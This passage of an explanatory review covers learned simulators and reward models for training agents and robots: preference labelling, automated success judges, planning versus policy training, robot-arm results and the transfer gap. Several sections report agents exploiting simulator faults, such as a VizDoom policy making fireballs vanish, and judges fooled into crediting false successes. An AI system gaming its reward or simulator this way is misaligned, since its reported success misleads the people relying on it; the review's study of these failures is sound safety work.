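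The two people disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others, excluding clips that either person skipped. DROPJ tolerates disagreement about pairs of safe clips well. When the researchers replaced 60% of the answers about these pairs with random ones, DROP and DROPe became much worse, while DROPJ lost less return and stayed almost entirely off the grass. A wrong answer about two safe clips can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did much more damage. DROPJ showed some resistance when up to 10% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, but broke down above 15%.

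### Potholes and other cars

The harder version of the game has three hazards: grass, potholes that slow the car, and other cars. Each has its own weight, and the most serious hazard in a pair of clips determines the label. If one clip shows the car hitting another car while on the grass, the weight for collisions applies. The user gave 1,000 answers when the game had only potholes and 1,500 when it also had other cars.

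With potholes alone, the results resembled those of the simpler game. With an ordinary weight of 0.75 and hazard weights of 1, the car spent fewer steps on the grass, hit fewer potholes and earned a higher return than with all weights set to 1. The return improved because the car loses time when it hits potholes.

This advantage became unclear after the researchers added other cars. The lower ordinary weight led to fewer collisions but more driving over potholes and grass, and they kept weights of 1 throughout as their reference. They attribute this to ordinary preferences now contributing to safety. A user tends to reject a clip that shows the car heading for an obstacle, even if the clip ends before the collision, and DROPJ records this as an ordinary preference between two safe clips. Lowering the weight of such preferences therefore weakens the early warning they give about collisions.

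Changing the weight for one hazard also affects how often the agent encounters the others. Reducing only the weight for collisions from 1 to 0.98 made the agent hit more cars. It also hit slightly more potholes, because a collision often pushes the car into one. Reducing only the weight for grass made the agent drive on the grass more often to keep its distance from cars and potholes, and it hit no cars and very few potholes.

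The initial gradient falls only from 0.5 to 0.48, so it can't easily explain the effect of such small changes in weight. A more likely explanation is that a label of 0.98 stops training from widening the difference in predicted reward beyond ln 49, or about 3.9, while a label of 1 sets no limit. A user who only wants to rank hazards by severity may therefore unknowingly set the sizes of the penalties too. Kazantzidis and colleagues hope that standard weights will emerge for common tasks, or that software could search for good ones.

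### Judging pictures that a network made

People who judge imagined clips need a rule for handling the simulator's faults. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw a reward of 0 if a video was too blurred to follow, and to ignore any half-transparent or distorted apple. DROPJ lets the user skip the question. Rahtz and colleagues' reward model therefore learns that blur is neutral, while DROPJ's learns nothing about blur and may give it any value.

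In the 3D game, a blurred picture scores 0 and a picture of the edge scores −1, so if the simulator's predictions blur as the agent nears the edge, a plan that leads there can look better than it should. This is an inference from the scoring rule. Rahtz and colleagues do not report that it happened.

Simulator faults also caused reward faults in other ways. When apples shimmered in and out of the predicted images, the predicted reward rose and fell with them. Sometimes the predicted reward failed to rise steadily as the agent approached an apple, or missed the exact value that triggered the bonus. In rare cases it did not respond to an apple in plain view. A shimmering apple could also trigger the bonus by disappearing at the right moment, as an apple does when eaten.

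One advantage of this arrangement is that, under MPC, the reward model in the 3D game never has to score a real picture. It scores only decoded predictions, which are the same kind of blurry picture it trained on. In DROPJ, the first latent state of each plan comes from a real frame and the rest are predictions.

A reward model trained only on decoded images may respond unpredictably to real camera images, which are sharper and contain details that the decoder never produces. This matters if the model has to score real images, for example to check whether the robot is still safe during operation or to continue training on the robot itself. Passing each real frame through the encoder and decoder first could help, because it makes the frame resemble the training images. However, this also removes anything the simulator cannot represent, so a small object on the road might be missing from the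 image that the reward model scores.

A reward model can learn to rely on superficial cues such as colour. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the road or the grass in Car Racing, the agent still drove well, but it did much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with the road and green with the grass, and needed at least one of those colours to guide the planner.

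### Automated judges of success

Researchers who train robots in learned simulators often replace the human judge with a program, because training uses far more imagined videos than people could watch. The program scores each video 1 if the robot completed its task and 0 if it didn't. A network can be trained to do this on recordings whose outcome y is known. The usual loss is −Σ [y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)], where q is the predicted probability of success. This is the same formula as for comparisons, applied to one video at a time.

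*WMPO* (2025) uses a trained reward model of this kind. Liu and colleagues have the simulator predict a reward along with the video, and count values above 0.9 as success. This avoids the need for a separate network, but a simulator that wrongly shows a successful grasp may well predict a high reward for it too. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images. GPT-4o receives every third frame and the instruction given to the robot, and returns a short explanation and a score of 0 or 1. The policies trained on these scores did better on a real robot arm in most of the tasks tested, so the scores contain useful information.

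A false success can occur because the simulator shows a success that would not have happened in the real world, or because the judge labels a video as a success when it does not show one.

*DreamTrue* (2026) isolates the first kind by having people judge the videos. Several simulators predicted the results of 240 action sequences for two-armed robots, and a hand-built simulator supplied the true outcomes. For the baseline simulators, the apparent success rate was roughly 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate. A policy that always fails would appear to succeed almost 9% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to reach 18%. Most of these false successes were failed grasps that the simulator showed as successful. A better judge cannot correct this error, because the video does show a success. The simulator introduced in *DreamTrue*, which is trained specifically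 to follow the robot's actions, almost removed the bias and reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

*RoboWorld* (2026) gives examples of the second kind. GPT-4o sometimes gave scores of 4 or 5, meaning near-success or success, to videos in which almost nothing moved. Over about 100 videos, its average score was about one point higher than a person's. It did recognise many of the simulator's faults, such as objects that fell apart when the robot touched them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

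A classifier trained for one set of tasks can be more accurate. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested one on videos from a hand-built simulator, where the outcome is known. The classifier recognised 268 of 276 successes and estimated the overall success rate at 58.4%, compared with a true rate of 55.2%. These figures imply that it mistook about 24 of 224 failures (11%) for successes and missed only 3% of the successes. The test videos did not come from the learned simulator, so the result excludes any errors caused by blurred or distorted pictures. The classifier trains on clean recordings and then judges imagined ones, which is the reverse of the mismatch in the 3D game.

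Automated judges tend to mistake failures for successes, and a stricter threshold can reduce these errors. *VLAW* (2026) trained a small vision-language model to answer yes or no to whether a video showed success, and found that it answered "yes" too often. Counting only videos where the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the number of false successes. The threshold also excludes some real successes, which is usually acceptable for training, but it does not catch failures that the model rates as very likely successes.

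Repeated judgements have a similar limit because they can share the same error. To evaluate a finished policy, Sharma and colleagues ask GPT-4o about each video five times and take the majority answer. If each answer were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But when the simulator shows a failed grasp as successful, all five answers are based on the same misleading video.

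False successes are particularly damaging when a task is hard. Sharma and colleagues train on groups of eight attempts at the same task and value each attempt by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. If four attempts succeed, each success gets a value of about 0.9. If all eight fail but the judge passes one, that attempt gets about 2.5, which pushes the policy strongly towards whatever fooled the judge. Without the error, the group would have had no effect on the policy, because the method discards groups in which all scores are equal. Sharma and colleagues list mistaken verdicts as a limitation and leave reward hacking to future work.

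The scoring rule in their prompt covers only whether the robot completed the instruction. A robot arm that puts the cup on the plate but knocks a glass off the table gets the same score as one that does the job cleanly. Researchers could add a separate question about safety, as DROPJ does for human judges, but the automated judge sees only one frame in three and could miss events that may last only a few frames.

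## Turning the simulator and reward model into behaviour

Once the agent has a simulator and a reward model, it can either plan as it acts or follow a policy trained in advance. Rahtz and colleagues use planning, as does DROPJ, while most of the recent robot research uses trained policies.

### Planning while the agent acts

In the 3D game, MPC repeats five steps until the episode ends.

1. *Summarise the past.* The simulator's encoder turns all the real pictures of the episode so far into a latent state.
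2. *Draw up candidates.* A program generates 128 sequences of 100 commands. Each starts with a random number of turns, all to the left or all to the right, and then goes straight ahead.
3. *Imagine.* The simulator predicts the 100 pictures that would follow from each sequence.
4. *Score.* The reward model scores every picture, and the program adds the bonus for eating an apple. If r̂ₖ is the result for step k, the total for the sequence is Σ 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ r̂ₖ.
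5. *Act.* The agent carries out the first 50 commands of the sequence with the highest total.

The program samples sequences at random because the bonus jumps from 0 to 100, which gives a gradient-based search no slope to follow. If all turns are the same size, only about 200 such sequences exist, and 128 random draws include nearly half of them.

Rahtz and colleagues chose MPC for its simplicity, since it needs no training beyond the two networks, but it needs a lot of computing while the agent acts. A full 900-step episode takes 18 plans, for which the simulator predicts 230,400 pictures. Those 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes to run with 50 machines working in parallel. The game can wait for each plan, but a robot would stand still for 50 seconds after every 0.8 seconds of movement. Computers have become faster since 2022, but simulators have become larger. At nine frames per second,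 a single copy of the WoVR+ simulator would take more than 20 minutes to produce the pictures for one such plan.

The agent doesn't react to anything it sees during the 0.8 seconds it takes to carry out 50 commands. If the simulator has placed the edge slightly too far away, the agent still completes the sequence. Nothing else moves on the platform, so the danger comes mainly from such errors. In traffic, a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel almost 12 metres without responding to a pedestrian. Replanning after every 10 commands would reduce the delay to under 0.2 seconds but require five times as much computation. Looking 100 steps ahead gives some protection, because the planner can reject a sequence that is harmless for 50 steps but takes the agent over the edge soon afterwards.

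The large bonus for eating an apple weakens this protection. Once a candidate sequence starts to go straight, it never turns again, so after reaching an apple it must continue in the same direction, possibly to the edge. A sequence that eats an apple and scores −1 at every later step still totals about 37, regardless of when it reaches the apple. A safe sequence that scores 0.5 throughout, because a close apple stays in view, totals about 32. The planner would therefore choose the dangerous sequence over the safe one, although the agent might still turn back when it next replans. Rahtz and colleagues do not list this among the failures they observed.

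Planning lets researchers inspect the action sequences the planner rejected. In one episode, an apple was in view but the agent went the other way. The candidates had included a sequence that went to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to the apple. Researchers can also start the simulator from the moment of a failure and steer by hand while watching the predicted reward. If they correct the reward model, the next plan uses the new version, whereas a policy would have to train again.

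### Training a policy in the simulator

Training a policy does most of the computation before the agent acts. The policy chooses an action from the latest predicted image, the simulator predicts what follows, and these steps repeat until the trajectory is complete. The reward model scores the trajectory, and an update makes the policy more likely to choose actions that led to high scores. After many repetitions, the policy can choose actions without first simulating their consequences. Piergiovanni, Wu and Ryoo (2018), in *Learning Real-World Robot Policies by Dreaming*, ran their policy in real time on a small processor.

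*Actor-critic* methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from a state. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, imagine only 16 steps at a time and use the critic to estimate the rest. Their target for the return from step t is

Vₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁].

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount. λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the imagined rewards and less to the critic. At the last imagined step, V is the critic's estimate. An action becomes more likely if its return is higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is lower. In principle, the critic can learn that a position is bad because a fall tends to follow hundreds of steps later, which the planner in the 3D game could not detect. But the policy then also depends on the critic being right.

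*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) works without a critic. *WMPO*, World-Gymnast and WoVR+ all use it to improve large policies that take in camera pictures and a written instruction, and that have already learned to imitate human demonstrations. In World-Gymnast and WoVR+, the policy makes eight imagined attempts from the same starting picture. This would be hard to arrange with a real robot. The value of attempt i relative to its group, called its *advantage*, depends on its score Rᵢ, which is 1 or 0:

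Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Let ρ be the probability of an action under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the version that made the attempts. The update changes the policy to increase the average, over all attempts and steps, of

min(ρÂᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)Âᵢ),

where "clip" replaces a value outside the two limits with the nearest limit. Sharma and colleagues set ε₁ to 0.2 and ε₂ to 0.28. The update therefore stops encouraging an action from a successful attempt once its probability has risen by 28%, and stops discouraging one from a failed attempt once its probability has fallen by 20%. These limits prevent a single batch of attempts from changing the policy too much.

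All actions in an attempt share the same advantage, so if a robot arm scrapes the table on its way to a successful grasp, the update makes both the scrape and the grasp more likely.

GRPO also needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, because a group of attempts with equal scores provides no training signal. *Physical Canvas* (2026), which uses a simulator of vision and touch, raised a weak policy's average success rate on four real tasks from 11.2% to 19.1%. But the rate stayed at zero on two of them, inserting a test tube and handling a Rubik's cube.

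A simpler method keeps only the imagined attempts that a judge counts as successful and trains the policy to imitate them. Zhou and colleagues compared this with GRPO in the hand-built simulator RoboTwin. From a fixed set of starting positions, the two methods reached 91% and 92% success. From random positions, imitation raised success only from 72.7% to 76.6%, while GRPO reached 93.8%. Unlike imitation, GRPO can learn from failures, and it probably used many more imagined attempts.

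Piergiovanni and colleagues compared planning with trained policies in the same learned simulator. The task was to drive a wheeled robot to an object about two metres away, and they measured success using recordings with known positions. Planning with MPC succeeded in 28% of the trials, while always driving straight ahead succeeded in 22%. Policies trained by three methods from the same recorded starting images succeeded in 50% to 54%.

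The reward probably put planning at a disadvantage. The robot lost 1 point per action until it reached the object and earned 100. Since it could move at most 20 centimetres per action, it typically needed at least nine actions to get there. Plans of the same length that fell short all had the same predicted return, however close they came to the object. The gradual curves drawn for the 3D game suit a planner much better.

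### Early tests on real robots

To build their simulator, Piergiovanni and colleagues had the robot drive around an office at random. They recorded 400 trajectories, about 40,000 pictures, and labelled the pictures in which the robot had reached an object such as a volleyball or a backpack. A network trained on these labels supplied the rewards. Two policies then trained entirely in the learned simulator. One learned to approach the object, and the other learned to avoid it, with a reward for distance travelled and a penalty of 100 for reaching the object.

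On the real robot, the best version reached the object in 60% of 15 trials and, in a separate task, avoided it in all ten trials. With objects not in the recordings, it reached them in 60% of trials and avoided them in 90%. This version of the simulator used a separate decoder for each object, so its latent state did not need to encode the object's appearance. A version with one decoder for all objects avoided familiar objects just as well but avoided unfamiliar ones in only 20% of trials.

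The avoidance task is unusual in this literature because it directly tests whether a robot stays away from something. But ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Touching a backpack also does no harm, whereas if the object had been dangerous, the random driving at the start would have been a risk.

Wu and colleagues used a learned simulator to speed up real trial and error. Their robots started with no recordings or demonstrations. While each robot acted in the real world, a computer trained the simulator on the robot's latest experience and the policy on simulated trajectories. A four-legged robot that began on its back rolled over within 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. With a standard method that had no learned simulator, the robot learned only to roll over. Two robot arms learned to move objects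 between bins in 8 to 10 hours.

This is very fast for learning from scratch, but it does not avoid accidents. The four-legged robot fell repeatedly during training and had a protective shell. Wu and colleagues list wear and possible repairs as a limitation.

Continued learning helps when conditions change. When the researchers began pushing the walking robot with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. One robot arm had trained only after sunset, and its performance collapsed when the morning sun shone into the room, but it recovered after about five hours of further learning. A policy that has finished training in a simulator could not adapt this way without new real experience.

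### Mining a diamond from recordings alone

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent for a much longer task without any real trial and error. The real environment is again a video game, Minecraft, and the goal is to mine a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent, Dreamer 4, trained on 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors and did not enter the game until its final test.

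The simulator first learned to predict the recordings. The researchers then trained it to predict rewards and imitate the players on 20 tasks, with rewards taken from a log of game events. For this stage, they drew half of the recordings at random and half from successful play. They trained the simulator's predictions of what happens next only on the random half, to keep those predictions from becoming too optimistic. Finally, they trained the policy in the simulator with an actor-critic method.

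A penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of the version that imitated the players. WMPO and World-Gymnast omit this kind of penalty, which saves memory and encourages new behaviour but removes a restraint on policies that move far from what people have demonstrated.

Dreamer 4's update also uses only whether an imagined outcome is better or worse than expected, not by how much. This keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating the others. But it could be a drawback for an agent that has to avoid accidents, because the update discourages an action that led to a fall only as strongly as one that led to a slightly slower route.

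In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. A policy that only imitated the players, built on the general-purpose model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Practice in the simulator helped most with the hardest steps. The agent found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, which is far from reliable, but no earlier agent had obtained one from recordings alone.

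Hafner and colleagues chose this setting because letting a partly trained policy control a physical robot is often unsafe. They also trained their simulator on recordings of a real robot. People could steer the simulated robot to pick up objects or flip over a bowl, but the researchers did not train a robot policy in the simulator.

### Results with robot arms in 2026

Sharma and colleagues tested World-Gymnast on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks. The table compares it with the starting policy, which only imitated demonstrations, and with two alternatives. One continued training by imitating imagined successes, and the other used reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of the same type of robot. The ± values are standard errors.

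| Task | Starting policy | Imitating imagined successes | Training in SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

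World-Gymnast did best on three tasks, by a wide margin on the two with the eggplant. It didn't improve on the starting policy at closing the drawer. Training in SIMPLER gave a better result on that task, but the 12-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The comparison with SIMPLER is somewhat uneven. SIMPLER had the advantage of digital copies of the four test scenes, whereas World-Gymnast did not train on these tasks. But the starting policy rarely completed any task in SIMPLER except closing the drawer, so Sharma and colleagues had to reward partial progress there. The results therefore reflect differences in both the reward and the simulator.

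This kind of learned simulator needs only one picture to represent a new scene, so Sharma and colleagues trained the policy further from the first picture of a test scene, without any real attempts. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on the other tasks generally fell. This method is a compromise between the two routes, because the computing happens after the robot has seen the scene, as in planning, but produces a policy that can react as it acts. In a separate experiment, they updated the simulator with about 100 real attempts per task, and training in the updated version raised success at closing the drawer to 95%.

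For WoVR+, Zhou and colleagues started with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a towel. They ran this policy on the real robot 120 times per task (720 in total) to train the simulator and the reward models. They then updated the policy 50 times in the simulator, using 512 imagined attempts per update (25,600 in total) and no further real data. The success rate rose on all six tasks, and the average increased from 39.2% to 55.8%, or from 47 to 67 successes in 120 test attempts.

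A test in RoboTwin shows how this compares with ordinary trial and error. The table gives success rates from random starting positions.

| Where the policy trained after imitation | Adjusting a bottle | Ringing a bell |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| RoboTwin itself, with a matched number of attempts | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| Ctrl-World, an older learned simulator | 76.6% | 78.5% |
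| WoVR+ | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| RoboTwin itself, with unlimited attempts | 94.5% | 98.8% |

With the same amount of experience in the environment where the policy finally acts, training in the learned simulator worked much better than training directly in that environment. Unlimited trial and error there was still slightly better. This is encouraging for tasks where real attempts are dangerous, because the learned simulator achieved most of the possible improvement with far fewer real attempts.

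The phone-packing task shows that training in a simulator can also make a policy worse. Zhou and colleagues started imagined attempts at each of the task's four stages. In one version, the policy practised all four stages equally, and the robot packed the phone in 75% of 20 trials. In a second version, it practised each stage in proportion to how often attempts from the beginning reached it, and success was only 20%, compared with 30% for the starting policy. The second version completed the last stage, closing the lid, in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 for the first version and 6 of 7 for the starting policy. Both versions used the same simulator and reward models. An agent that seldom practises near a rare hazard might similarly lose a safe habit it had learned from demonstrations.

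Other groups also report that the gains carry over to real robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) improved a policy on four tasks, with the largest gains on the laptop and cup tasks. *Physical Canvas* also improved a policy that was stronger than the one that stayed at zero on two tasks. The averages below weight all tasks equally, but the studies used different robots and tasks, so comparing rows does not show which method is better.

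| Study | Real tasks | Before training in the simulator | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 4 | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| *Physical Canvas*, stronger policy | 4 | 59.1% | 70.8% |

Several groups, using different simulators and robots, have found that behaviour trained inside a learned simulator can work on real robots. The size of the gain is less certain, because each group tested its own method and often made only about 20 attempts per task.

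The gain also depends on how well the simulator follows actions. In *GroundedDream*, practice in a simulator trained on 80 real trajectories raised average success on four real tasks by 20 points. Practice in the same simulator before its physics was aligned with the recordings raised it by only 8 points. Chen and colleagues had policies imitate imagined successes from two simulators. With their own simulator, which they had trained on a wide range of actions, success improved on all four real tasks. With Ctrl-World, which was trained only on expert demonstrations, success on two of those tasks did not improve or got worse.

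WMPO first updates its simulator with the policy's real attempts, so that the simulator can reproduce the policy's failures, and then trains the policy in imagination. In tests in a hand-built simulator, its policies learned to correct their own mistakes, for example when fitting a square part over a peg, although no demonstration showed this. *WorldSample* (2026) compares WMPO with methods that keep practising on the real robot. On five real tasks, WMPO had an average success rate of 69%, while HIL-SERL, which learns on the robot with human corrections, reached 56%. The best result, 82%, came from the method introduced in *WorldSample*, which also practises on the robot but uses a learned simulator to learn more from each attempt.

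### Task success is not the same as safety

These robot-arm studies measured how often the robot completed its task, not how often it entered an unsafe state. In WoVR+'s towel-folding task, for example, an attempt in which the robot stopped harmlessly before touching the towel would count as a failure. A higher success rate may mean fewer accidents, but it could also come from faster and rougher movements.

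The rewards used in training have the same limitation. WoVR+ ignores everything in an imagined attempt after its classifier first detects success, and WMPO counts an attempt as successful if any short clip in it looks successful enough. A robot that stood a bottle upright and then knocked it over could get full credit under either rule.

These methods also did not avoid failures in the real world. Zhou and colleagues used 120 real attempts per task for their simulator, or 720 in total. If those attempts succeeded about as often as the starting policy did in the final tests, roughly 440 of them failed. That is tolerable only because a failure with cups or towels does little harm.

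Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit false physics in a learned simulator, and call for rigorous safety checks before anyone uses a policy where accidents would be serious. Before testing each policy on the real robot, they ran it in the learned simulator, partly to make sure it was safe to try. This check can catch obviously bad behaviour, but it uses the same simulator the policy trained in, so it would probably miss any danger that the simulator fails to show.

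## Why behaviour learned in the simulator fails outside it, and the remedies

The *transfer gap* is a policy's return in the learned simulator minus its return in the real environment. If a policy earns 90 points in the simulator and 60 in the real environment, the gap is 30. It can have four causes, which often act together: errors in the simulator's dynamics, errors in the reward model, situations missing from the recordings (such as a wet floor), and optimisation, which favours behaviour that the simulator and reward model overrate.

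Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, introduced dynamics and reward errors separately in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. They trained a policy in the normal game, then ran it in two altered versions. In one, wind pushed the agent back during jumps, so it fell short. In the other, the pictures stayed identical but the coin subtracted 10 points instead of adding 10. Comparing pictures can reveal the dynamics error but not the reward error.

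Optimisation creates a gap between predicted and actual returns even when the simulator's errors average out to zero. Suppose that 128 plans are equally good, and that their predicted returns have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is about 26 points too high on average. The prediction for a single plan chosen in advance would be correct on average. A simulator can therefore do well in tests with fixed behaviour and still overestimate the return of the plan that a planner picks.

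Hand-built simulators have transfer gaps too, but their faults are usually easier to describe. If a programmer sets the friction 10% too low, every skid is about 11% too long, wherever the robot is. An engineer can measure the real friction and correct the number. A learned simulator has no friction setting to correct, and it may predict skids well in the middle of the platform, where many recordings were made, but badly at the edge. It can also break rules that a hand-built simulator enforces automatically, for example by letting an apple vanish. But it can reproduce effects that nobody knows how to program, as long as the recordings show them.

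### How a small error per step becomes a large gap

The *simulation lemma* limits the transfer gap of any given policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper on exploration by Kearns and Singh. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let each step count γ times as much as the one before. Let ε be the largest error in the reward for any state and action, and δ the largest total-variation error in the dynamics. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real environment give to the same event. If δ = 0.001, the simulator's probability that the robot falls in the next step is never off by more than 0.1 percentage points. Then

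|gap| ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. With perfect rewards and δ = 0.001, the limit on the gap is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001, or 9.9 points. The second denominator is squared because an error can happen at any step and can spoil all the rewards that follow.

Lobel and Parr improve the limit by tracking how far the simulated and real situations still agree. After t steps, the two probability distributions over states overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Only the part outside the overlap can change the return, so with perfect rewards

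|gap| ≤ Σ γᵗ[1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

This gives 9.0 points in the example. The older formula replaces 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ with tδ, which is accurate for small errors but grows without bound. At δ = 0.02 it limits the gap to 198 points, although returns cannot exceed 100, while the newer formula limits it to 66. A policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by at most twice the limit, or 18 points in the first example.

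No better general limit is possible, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In the platform version of this case, the robot earns 1 point for every step it stays on. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. Its return is 100 in the simulator and 91 in reality, a loss of 9%, yet its probability of falling within 900 steps, the length of a full episode in the 3D game, is 59%. A small transfer gap is therefore weak evidence of safety, because discounting gives so little weight to rewards after the first few hundred steps that most of these falls barely affect the return.

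*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the reward do less damage than errors in the dynamics, because the reward term in the lemma has no square. A reward error of 0.01 at every step causes a loss of at most 1 point, while a dynamics error of the same size can cause a loss of about 50. But this comparison assumes that the reward error is small everywhere. If the reward model misses one hazard, ε can be as high as 1 and the lemma gives no useful guarantee.

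### Why accuracy on the recordings is not enough

The lemma uses the *largest* error for any state and action, but tests on held-out recordings measure the *average* error in situations the drivers visited. Suppose the simulator is perfect on 99.9% of 10 million recorded frames and completely wrong on the remaining 10,000, all near the edge. The average error is 0.001, the same as δ in the example above, but the largest error is 1, which raises the limit on the gap from 9 points to 99.

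The faulty region matters more when the new policy goes there often. If the policy spends 10% of its time near the edge, the simulator's average error is 0.1, a hundred times higher than in the recordings. Training can also push the policy towards the edge because the simulator shows no falls there. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, similarly warn that a simulator may be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step that a policy learns to repeat.

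*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also describes a second version of the lemma that does not use the largest error. Its limit has one term for the learned simulator's error and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. The second term grows during training because the aim is to find better behaviour than the recordings contain. Most remedies either keep the policy close to the recordings or add recordings of what the policy now does. Another approach makes the simulator's errors harder to exploit, and researchers first tried it in a shooting game.

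### The fireballs that never formed

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 experiment shows how large the gap can become. The real environment was Take Cover, a level of the video game VizDoom, where monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the agent can only dodge. The reward was the number of steps the agent survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The level counted as solved if the agent averaged more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes.

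The simulator trained on 10,000 episodes of random play. It predicted the next latent state, here a list of 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die in the next frame. These predictions were enough to replace the game, because survival was the only reward. The policy had only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm improved it by trying many slightly different versions in the simulator and building the next generation from the best ones.

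In early runs, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from ever firing in some episodes. If a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the policy found these tricks easily because its inputs included the simulator's internal memory, much as if a player could read the game engine's memory. The policies in WoVR+ receive pictures and joint positions but not the simulator's memory, though they can still exploit errors in the pictures.

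As a remedy, they made the simulator's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. A trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions works less reliably when the predictions vary. For each temperature, they trained a policy in the simulator and tested it in 100 episodes of the actual game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with standard deviations.

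| Temperature | In the simulator | In the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator nearly always produced the most likely continuation. A monster starting to fire was never the most likely next event, so no monster fired in the simulator, whatever the agent did. Most individual steps were still predicted correctly, but the one event that mattered was missing. The policy survived almost to the time limit in the simulator but did no better than random play in the actual game.

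At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game because fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the work, reports that a policy that coped with this survived for an average of 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the actual game. The required score was 750, and the best previous result on the public leaderboard was 820. At 1.30, the average was lower, but scores varied less between episodes, which someone concerned with safety might prefer.

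Scores in the simulator don't help in choosing the temperature because they are highest where the policies are worst, so somebody has to try the policies in the real environment. Testing the five temperatures took 500 episodes, and nearly all must have ended with the agent's death, since few can have lasted the full 2,100 steps. This does no harm in a game, but with a real robot it would defeat the purpose of learning in a simulator. The result is also uncertain, because Wellmer and Kwok (2021) report in *Dropout's Dream Land* that they could not reproduce the temperature results.

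### Many slightly different simulators

Engineers who use hand-built simulators often apply *domain randomisation*, which means varying friction, lighting and textures at random while the policy trains. A policy that works in all these variants has a better chance of working in the real environment, and it gains less from a trick that depends on a fault in one of them. The method needs settings that engineers can vary, and learned simulators lack them.

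Wellmer and Kwok create variants of the simulator with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. While the simulator trains, each unit is off with a probability of 5%, so the network learns to predict reasonably well with parts missing. While the policy trains, the probability is 10%, and the simulator draws a new set of units to switch off at every step. Each set gives a slightly different simulator, so the policy trains on a huge number of them with little more computation than training one requires.

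Tests of the method used Take Cover and a version of Car Racing. The Car Racing recordings came from a good driving policy that acted at random 10% of the time. The table gives returns in the actual games.

| Dropout while the policy trains | Take Cover | Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary simulator | 849 | 399 |
| New set of units at every step | 933 | 625 |
| New set at the start of each episode | 786 | 601 |
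| New set at every step, but no dropout while the simulator trained | 339 | −43 |
| Random play, for comparison | 210 | −50 |

The improvement is large in Car Racing and modest in Take Cover. Each figure comes from many test episodes with a single policy, so the table doesn't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. The fourth row shows that the variants must still represent the original task. A network trained with all its units on changes too much when some are switched off.

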